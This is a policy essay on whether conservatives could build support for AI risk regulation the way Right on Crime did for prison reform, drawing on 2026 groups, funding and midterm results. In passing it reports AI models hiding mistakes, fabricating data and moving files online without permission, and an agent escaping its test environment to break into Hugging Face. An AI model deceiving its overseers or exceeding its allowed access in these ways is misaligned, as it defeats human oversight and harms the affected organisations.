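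These posts are paid, which matters more for attracting talent than endorsements do. A single conservative institute now has at least three named people leading its AI work, more than the whole State Policy Network had on crime two years after Right on Crime's launch. But the institute calls its initiative "Winning the AI Race", and its stated purpose includes American leadership as well as safety, so people can build a career there without working on loss of control.

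Social conservatives have organized separately. The Alliance for a Better Future started in March 2026 and includes the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance, the Institute for Family Studies, the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. It planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising for tougher AI rules, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). The Daily Signal reported that its policy council has members from nine organizations and is chaired by Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative economic think tank. In early 2025, FAI had helped start A Future for the Family, a related hub for pro-family technology proposals, with Heritage and the Institute for Family Studies among its partners.

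Members of these groups start from harms that their supporters already recognize, such as chatbots that manipulate children. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* says the critics' proposals are sometimes vague and tend toward limits on minors' access to chatbots or on building data centers. It counts Hawley among the populists who have raised such concerns, along with more conventional Republicans such as Ron DeSantis. DeSantis had promised to repeal the First Step Act, so a conservative can evidently be hostile to prison reform and receptive to AI rules. Recruiters who worked only through the people Right on Crime had persuaded would miss some of the most likely supporters.

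Nolan started with religious freedom and moved on to sentencing, and conservatives might move from child safety to severe AI risks in the same way. So far there is little evidence for this. Protecting children from chatbots also requires different expertise from preventing an engineered pandemic, so an analyst hired to work on child safety would have to learn a good deal before working on pandemics.

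TPPF, which hosts Right on Crime, also works on AI policy. It published a paper on AI in 2024, criticized California-style rules in 2025 and had a part in the Texas AI law. Right on Crime did not do this work, but a legislator in another state who asked TPPF about AI would find conservatives who had already been through one state's debate.

### Public First Action's money for Republicans

Public First Action is a nonprofit that campaigns in both parties for AI safeguards. Its co-founders include Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Stewart, who chairs the America First Policy Institute's AI team. It had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The group has ties to three political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections: Defending Our Values for Republicans,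 Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and a third that works with both parties.

In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to support Republicans in the midterm elections. More than $7 million was for advertising that backed Hawley, Senators Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds. Other advertisements would support a dozen Republicans who had voted for or sponsored tighter control of semiconductors and sensitive technology, and members who had kept a ban on state AI laws out of the annual defense bill. The project would also pay for polling of conservatives' views on AI. Cotton had attacked the First Step Act's sentencing changes in 2018, so his inclusion is another sign that the two causes divide Republicans differently.

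The project also corrected an imbalance. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported from election filings that Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the second quarter and ended the quarter with about $1.3 million. Defending Our Values had less than $315,000. A Republican could reasonably have doubted the claim that Public First Action worked with both parties.

Like Right on Crime's list of names, this project mainly reassures politicians. Carson promised in June that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Public First Action can back that promise with campaign money, which TPPF could not do because it is a charity.

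The project does little directly to develop policy talent. Its advertising and polling employ consultants, not policy analysts, and Public First Action announced no training or hiring of policy staff as part of it. It could help indirectly if senators who win praise for supporting safeguards want aides who understand the subject, but the midterms were only a month ago, so it is too early to tell.

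Its largest known donor is the AI company Anthropic, which gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million on 21 July (Anthropic 2026), four days after news of the Republican project. The group can use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. Other donors must therefore pay for any election work in the project, although a large gift for one purpose makes it easier to raise money for another. Opponents can point out that Anthropic would have to follow the rules it is paying others to promote.

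### Humans First and its signatories

Humans First tried to organize the left and right together but soon gave up. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall. Joe Allen, an associate of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, represented the right, and one of the organizers came from the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later Humans First became a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had been active in the Tea Party and helped organize the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that a joint movement had been a great idea in theory, but that the two sides use different language and work in different ways.

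This fits Dagan and Teles's account of prison reform, in which each side spoke for itself. Humans First had instead asked both sides to join a single movement. One small group failing within weeks is weak evidence, but Kremer's explanation is close to Dagan and Teles's.

In May 2026 Humans First sent President Trump a letter asking for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release. More than 60 people signed, including Bannon, who told Axios that the letter "takes us next level" (*60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). They named severe threats to cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and biosecurity, and objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

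The letter is the nearest equivalent to Right on Crime's Statement of Principles, but it has different signers and, unlike the Statement, makes one specific demand. That demand was harder for some conservatives to accept. Even administration officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval.

About three dozen of the letter's signatories were church leaders, according to *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, a report from the Baltimore radio station WCBM. By contrast, many of Right on Crime's early signatories came from state think tanks. Pastors can reach voters, but few are likely to draft a testing law or explain one to a committee, so the letter offers much less policy talent than the Right on Crime list did.

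Kremer is the best example so far of a conservative whose concern moved from everyday harms to severe ones. She said she became involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or take their own lives. Within months her group, Humans First, was asking for the most advanced models to require government approval. But the group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, so it may have had that goal before she arrived.

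In October 2026 Humans First published a fuller program, an "America First AI Policy" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The visa restrictions make the platform recognizably conservative, which a demand for testing does not. They also make the whole platform harder for liberals to support, though liberals could still back individual items.

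### The conservative case against AI safety groups

Many conservatives think these efforts are a disguise. In Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel argues that effective altruists are funded by Bay Area progressives and want sweeping regulation that most conservatives see as a route to censorship. Because half the electorate distrusts them, he says, they needed a vehicle that did not appear to be theirs, and Humans First lets them "change the wrapper on a product" when they can't change the movement's beliefs.

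The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, made a broader version of the charge. It counted $5.9 billion in spending by the effective altruism movement over six years on left-of-center causes, grants, lobbying and other political work. It also found that the movement had retained half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections, and concluded that the movement hires enough Republicans to look bipartisan while its donors, staff and agenda remain overwhelmingly Democratic. The $5.9 billion covers far more than AI, so it gives little indication of how much went into AI policy. But the claim about staff is consistent with surveys of the movement's members.

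Some of the criticism of Humans First is also correct. The Center for AI Safety set up the project it came from, and Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz finances, provided early money. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years, that Humans First was already separate when she joined, and that it had taken no money from him. "I don't know who he is," she said. She accused her critics of taking money from large AI companies. A group can have outside origins and still be led by someone who believes in its cause. Bannon had also been warning his audience about AI and jobs for more than a year before the letter.

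The order of events is a bigger problem. Conservatives started TPPF's work on prisons, and liberal foundations joined later. At Humans First, the outside project and money came first and the conservative leader came last. Kremer cannot change this, whatever she believes. The groups started by Heritage and other long-established organizations are less open to the charge.

Others object less to the money than to the values of the people who would supervise AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving a role in overseeing AI to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. George Rasley, editor of the website ConservativeHQ, responded in *Don’t Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence* that METR's staff are "globalists" who believe in open borders and promote effective altruism. He also cited a New York Post report of overlaps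 between METR and Anthropic, which he thought raised conflicts of interest.

Rasley acknowledged dangers from AI. He opened with OpenAI's disclosure of six cases in which its models had hidden mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the internet without permission. He also described criminals and governments using AI for fraud and surveillance. He said he would be much less skeptical of AI if a model existed that put the Bible, the Constitution and other foundational American texts first. A reader who shares these views might well support independent testing of AI models if some or all of the testers were conservatives. This is an argument for recruiting people on the right, though Rasley did not make it.

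ConservativeHQ appears to be linked to Richard Viguerie, the direct-mail pioneer who signed Right on Crime's Statement. The site advertises his book *Takeover*, and its logo's file name contains the initials "RV". This does not establish what role, if any, he has there now, or whether he agrees with Rasley. At most, it suggests that signing the Statement does not predict where a conservative, or those around him, will stand on AI.

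Kremer and her critics share a grievance about censorship. When she announced the new Humans First, Kremer complained that the technology billionaires who had banned Trump from their platforms and silenced people who questioned official accounts of COVID now wanted to develop dangerous AI without restraint. Schachtel also fears censorship, but he concludes that government rules on AI would give the same kind of people more power over speech. FAI has taken this concern directly to an AI company, as one of three organizations that worked with Anthropic on a review of how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

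FAI has also trained critics of AI safety groups. Aiden Buzzetti, the president of the Bull Moose Project, was in the fellowship's first round in 2025, about a year before the Washington Examiner reported his group's findings on effective altruism. The fellowship evidently does not require agreement with AI safety groups, which helps its credibility on the right. It also means that the number of fellows doesn't show how many people will work to reduce AI risk.

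## How far prison reform's favorable conditions hold for AI risk

Dagan and Teles ended their 2015 study by telling activists and foundations not to expect the same success on other issues. They argued that prison reformers had worked under unusually favorable conditions. Conservatives could present the cause as a limit on government, and no major group in the Republican coalition opposed it. Voters had also stopped rewarding politicians for the old position, so reformers were no longer asking Republicans to give up an issue that won elections.

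They thought activists could use the same approach against military spending, surveillance or police militarization, because objections to all three are complaints about the state. They thought it unlikely to work where the goal is more regulation, taxes or spending. Their examples were President Obama's health law and measures against global warming, where they saw no way forward unless one party acted alone.

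AI risk policy mostly means rules for companies, such as mandatory tests, outside audits and reports of dangerous incidents, which makes it look more like climate policy than prison reform. But each condition is a matter of degree, and the autumn of 2026 produced a good deal of evidence on all of them.

### Rules for companies as a conservative cause

On 14 September 2026 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT", and he called AI risk a "HOAX" (Nicastro 2026, *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*). A day earlier he had acknowledged a need for some regulation but worried about giving up America's lead over China (ABC7 San Francisco 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

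Nicastro writes in The American Conservative that Trump's supporters have settled on beating China as their main argument. Jodey Arrington, a Republican congressman from Texas, made this argument later that month when he said the country should err on the side of innovation. Foxhall and Dey (2026) reported in *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* that a former chief executive of the job site Indeed called the argument false.

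Pat Nolan never had to answer an objection like the one that AI rules would let China win. He could remind conservatives that they distrusted government and ask why prisons should be an exception. That reminder doesn't address the fear of China, which is about national strength rather than the size of the state.

The administration is less united than Trump's posts suggest. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight. They encouraged a voluntary review of new models. The Commerce Department manages the review and has already applied it to top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. David Sacks, a venture investor, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon are wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition.

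Trump has given a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, 120 days to reconcile these camps under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, told Curi that fixed rules would have unintended consequences. He and other officials prefer that companies police themselves through outside audits and reports to their boards, which they think expose a company to serious consequences under securities law. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own standards body (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The task force has told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). So the White House already accepts versions of the tests, audits and incident reports that many AI safety advocates want, and mainly objects to writing them into law.

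Some conservatives have looked for ways to control companies without a new agency. *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (Bolt, 2026) proposes relying on existing tort law, under which injured people sue whoever harmed them. This fits conservative ideas about responsibility, and the courts already exist. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster, so the threat of being sued is least effective against the largest risks.

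A federal bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require developers of the most advanced models to hire a private auditor licensed by a Commerce Department office. The auditor would judge whether the company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate, but the text does not yet force companies to follow the auditor's advice, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

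Other parts of AI policy fit Dagan and Teles's condition more easily. Republican leaders tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and a column in TheBlaze urged the party to correct course before it ceded the issue to the left. A conservative can oppose such a ban by defending the states against Washington. This reduces the risk of severe harm only if the states pass rules for companies, which brings back the original difficulty.

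The populist right may not need a limited-government argument. On 9 September, Joe Allen, the Bannon associate who had spoken for the right at the first Humans First meeting, debated Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale in Dallas. Allen called the data center an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies". He was probably referring to an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Smith (2026) reported the event under the headline *AI loses a Dallas debate*.

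One hard-right audience is weak evidence of what most Republicans think. But Allen had presented loss of control, the most abstract AI risk, as a question of border security, where conservatives already expect the government to act. Dagan and Teles described a party growing more hostile to the state. By 2026 part of the right was willing to use the state against large companies, so Dagan and Teles's first condition may matter less now than in 2015.

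### Technology investors as a party ally

The police and prosecutors who opposed prison reform were not among the Republican coalition's core groups. AI rules have richer opponents, including Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that wants one federal law to replace state rules. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to AI politics, lists among the network's donors the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. These donors also have sympathizers in the administration, who may help them more than campaign spending could.

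But the investors are unusual party allies, because their network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. In a Florida House race, it backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First Action's network, which favors AI safeguards, backed the Republican, Scott Singer. The investors also bring the party few voters, whereas oil and mining companies employ many people in Republican states.

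The industry is also divided. Anthropic's $40 million went to the side that wants binding rules. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and governments to slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, and so did nearly 1,400 other employees of leading AI companies, Nicastro reports. By Gage's figures, super PACs on the investors' side spent $27.9 million on the 2026 elections, and those on the other side $44.4 million.

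The AI industry's division over regulation makes it easier to defeat, but it does not make Anthropic's money welcome on the right. Leading the Future argues that regulation protects established companies from competitors. A conservative who agrees will see a large AI company's support for rules as self-interest, and would still see it that way if every AI executive publicly supported regulation.

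### What voters did in November

Republican voters are more worried about AI than Trump is. GZERO Media cites a poll in which 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. More than 70 percent of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026).

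Until recently, it was unclear whether such opinions affected votes. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted an observer who was not convinced that AI was "a top priority for voters." That November, 56 percent of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI and data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their choice.

Data centers probably explain much of this. Gage reports that voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. By August, Republican politicians were responding. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had once called his state "the epicenter of AI development", but after a Democratic opponent attacked him, he proposed restricting data centers in rural areas and ending their tax incentives. In Wisconsin, the Republican nominee for governor ran advertisements against "data center David Crowley", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*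 (2026). But people can object to a data center's use of land and electricity without worrying about engineered pandemics or loss of control.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that voters' anger over data centers helped them in key races. The table gives Gage's account of how the main AI spenders did.

| Spender | Main sources of money | Results |
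|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists, OpenAI's president | Lost all three competitive general-election races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First network | Anthropic, its chief executive and researchers | All four Democrats listed won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All 11 targets lost |

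The 11 targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the national swing toward Democrats.

Gage also counts three Republican Senate candidates who lost despite support from the Alliance for a Better Future. The guide describes the alliance as pro-AI, but it launched in March as a campaign for tougher AI rules. If the launch description is right, those defeats count against supporters of tougher rules.

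Cryptocurrency companies, which also want light regulation, did no better. They and the AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called, putting $74.7 million behind losers and $28.3 million behind winners, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

The election results show that money could not save candidates who opposed regulation, but they are not evidence that voters rewarded any Republican for favoring it, since most of the Republicans whom Public First's own network supported also lost. Public First therefore overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

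Dagan and Teles's condition therefore holds, in the sense that light regulation of AI won few votes in 2026, but for a different reason than it did on crime. Voters had turned their attention away from crime, so a Republican could change position without much notice. They started paying attention to AI in a year when Democrats benefited, and the backers of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance want Democrats to be known as the party that stands up to the industry. If they succeed, a Republican who supports AI rules will seem to be joining the other side. Some Republicans also gain from the old position. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* points out that technology stocks have surged since Trump took office, so Republicans who own them have done well.

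Seven House Republicans still joined the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which 26 members announced on 19 November. One of its three chairs is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the announcement mentioned catastrophic misuse and "loss of control over advanced systems" and cited the Hugging Face break-in. The members plan to support bipartisan bills and to bring in developers and independent experts after security incidents.

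Joining a caucus is a small commitment, as signing Right on Crime's Statement was, and the seven members are a small share of House Republicans. But they can vote on bills, and Right on Crime never added serving politicians to its list. The seven also joined two weeks after Republicans did badly in an election, and against the wishes of a Republican president.

Any bill they support has to get past that president. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to push Congress toward light rules that address the main concerns. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, which would take dozens of House Republicans. Without them, advocates of AI risk policy must accept what Trump will sign or wait until he leaves office in January 2029.

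### A state to point to

Right on Crime could point to a Republican state that had declined to build prisons and had not seen crime rise. The obvious counterpart in AI policy is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Abbott signed in 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. A Republican legislature passed it and the Texas Public Policy Foundation took part in the debate, so its conservative credentials are as good as those of the 2007 prison package.

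The act prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intention of, for example, encouraging self-harm or crime, or unlawfully discriminating against people. But when a model helps a terrorist make a virus, or escapes control, its developer usually did not intend either outcome. A conservative could therefore cite the act as proof that Republicans can regulate AI without driving companies away, but not as a test of policies against severe risks.

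California, New York and Illinois have laws that do address those risks. Transformer describes the first two as transparency laws, and under the Illinois law auditors check whether companies follow their own safety plans. But New York's law takes effect only in January 2027, and Democrats govern all three states, so a Republican legislator would probably see the laws as examples to avoid.

Utah may be a better place to look. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won a state Senate race there after months of public defiance on AI safety, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But his victory doesn't give other states a policy to copy, and any state that passes an AI law may face a fight with Trump, who has issued an order against such laws. Texas faced no such federal opposition when it funded drug treatment in 2007.

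Even a good AI law would be hard to evaluate. Texas could judge its prison reforms by comparing its prison population with a forecast and its crime rate with other states'. But companies sell the same AI models everywhere, so a model that auditors checked under Illinois law is also on sale in Texas, and no state is left unaffected for comparison. The absence of a disaster would prove little, since none might have happened anyway. The law also would not produce savings like the $443.9 million that Texas could claim in its 2007 budget.

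A state that passed an AI law would have to count smaller things, such as the incidents companies reported, the faults auditors found before a model's release, and the cost of compliance. It would also help if AI companies kept investing there and the Republicans who voted for the law kept their seats. Their reelection may matter most, since the Texas prison package served mainly as a sign that reform was politically safe. An AI law could provide the same sign after a single election.

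### Nolan's fourteen years and the end of the decade

Nolan had a paid post in prison policy from 1996, but he had no list of signatories until 2010, and the First Step Act took another eight years. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that the company was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade." According to Nicastro, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, said that Coxon was correct and put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10 percent. Both know the technology well, but no one can check their predictions, and other experts expect slower progress. If they are even roughly right, a campaign that started now would have about four years.

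Parts of prison reform moved faster. Texas passed its package 28 months after Jerry Madden became a committee chairman, and TPPF launched a national campaign five years after hiring Marc Levin. Much of Nolan's wait was for crime to fall, which he could not speed up. Dagan and Teles think his early work paid off because reformers were ready when the opportunity came. On AI the order is reversed, because voters are already worried while conservatives have only begun to build the relationships and expertise they would need. Money can help them build expertise faster, but it can do little to build trust. Nolan's friends listened to him because of friendships going back to the 1960s.

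The timing makes this worse. If a strong federal law has to wait for the next president, less than two years would remain before the end of 2030. Prison reform could also recover from an early defeat. Nolan's 1995 attempt to equalize crack and powder cocaine sentences failed, but the 2010 law that narrowed the gap still helped people sentenced after it. AI safety advocates cannot count on a second attempt if the first comes too late.

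### Closer to climate policy or to prison reform?

The best argument against the comparison is that AI closely resembles climate change. In both cases, experts warn of harms that most people have not experienced, the remedy is to regulate profitable companies, wealthy donors have a stake in the outcome, and a Republican president calls the danger a hoax. Evangelicals who vouched for "creation care" could not overcome energy companies' influence in the party, and Bannon's signature may likewise fail to win the party's support for AI testing.

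Prison reform also had a deadline that AI policy lacks. If Texas legislators had done nothing in 2007, they would have had to pay for thousands of new prison beds, and the state's own budget staff gave them the number. A legislator who does nothing about AI faces no such expense until something goes wrong. AI advocates are also asking Republicans to build something new, while prison reformers were asking them to stop building prisons.

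However, Republicans and Democrats worry about AI in almost equal numbers, while they divide over climate change. In polling that the House caucus cited, 43 percent of voters trusted neither party to manage AI. Rules for the most advanced models would affect a handful of companies, some of which are asking for them, whereas climate rules affect every driver and factory. The July break-in gave Allen's audience and the House caucus the same concrete example without requiring either to accept the other's reasons for worrying about it, which is the transpartisan pattern Dagan and Teles described. The threat of a veto also puts Republicans in the position Adam Gelb of Pew saw them in on prisons, where "conservatives hold the cards".

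Conditions for AI risk policy resemble those for prison reform more closely than Dagan and Teles's rule about regulation would predict. The biggest exception is Trump, because no Republican of his standing led the opposition to prison reform while Right on Crime was growing. He will leave office, but the investors who also oppose AI risk policy intend to continue after he does. Leading the Future finished the 2026 campaign with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028, when Republicans will choose his successor.
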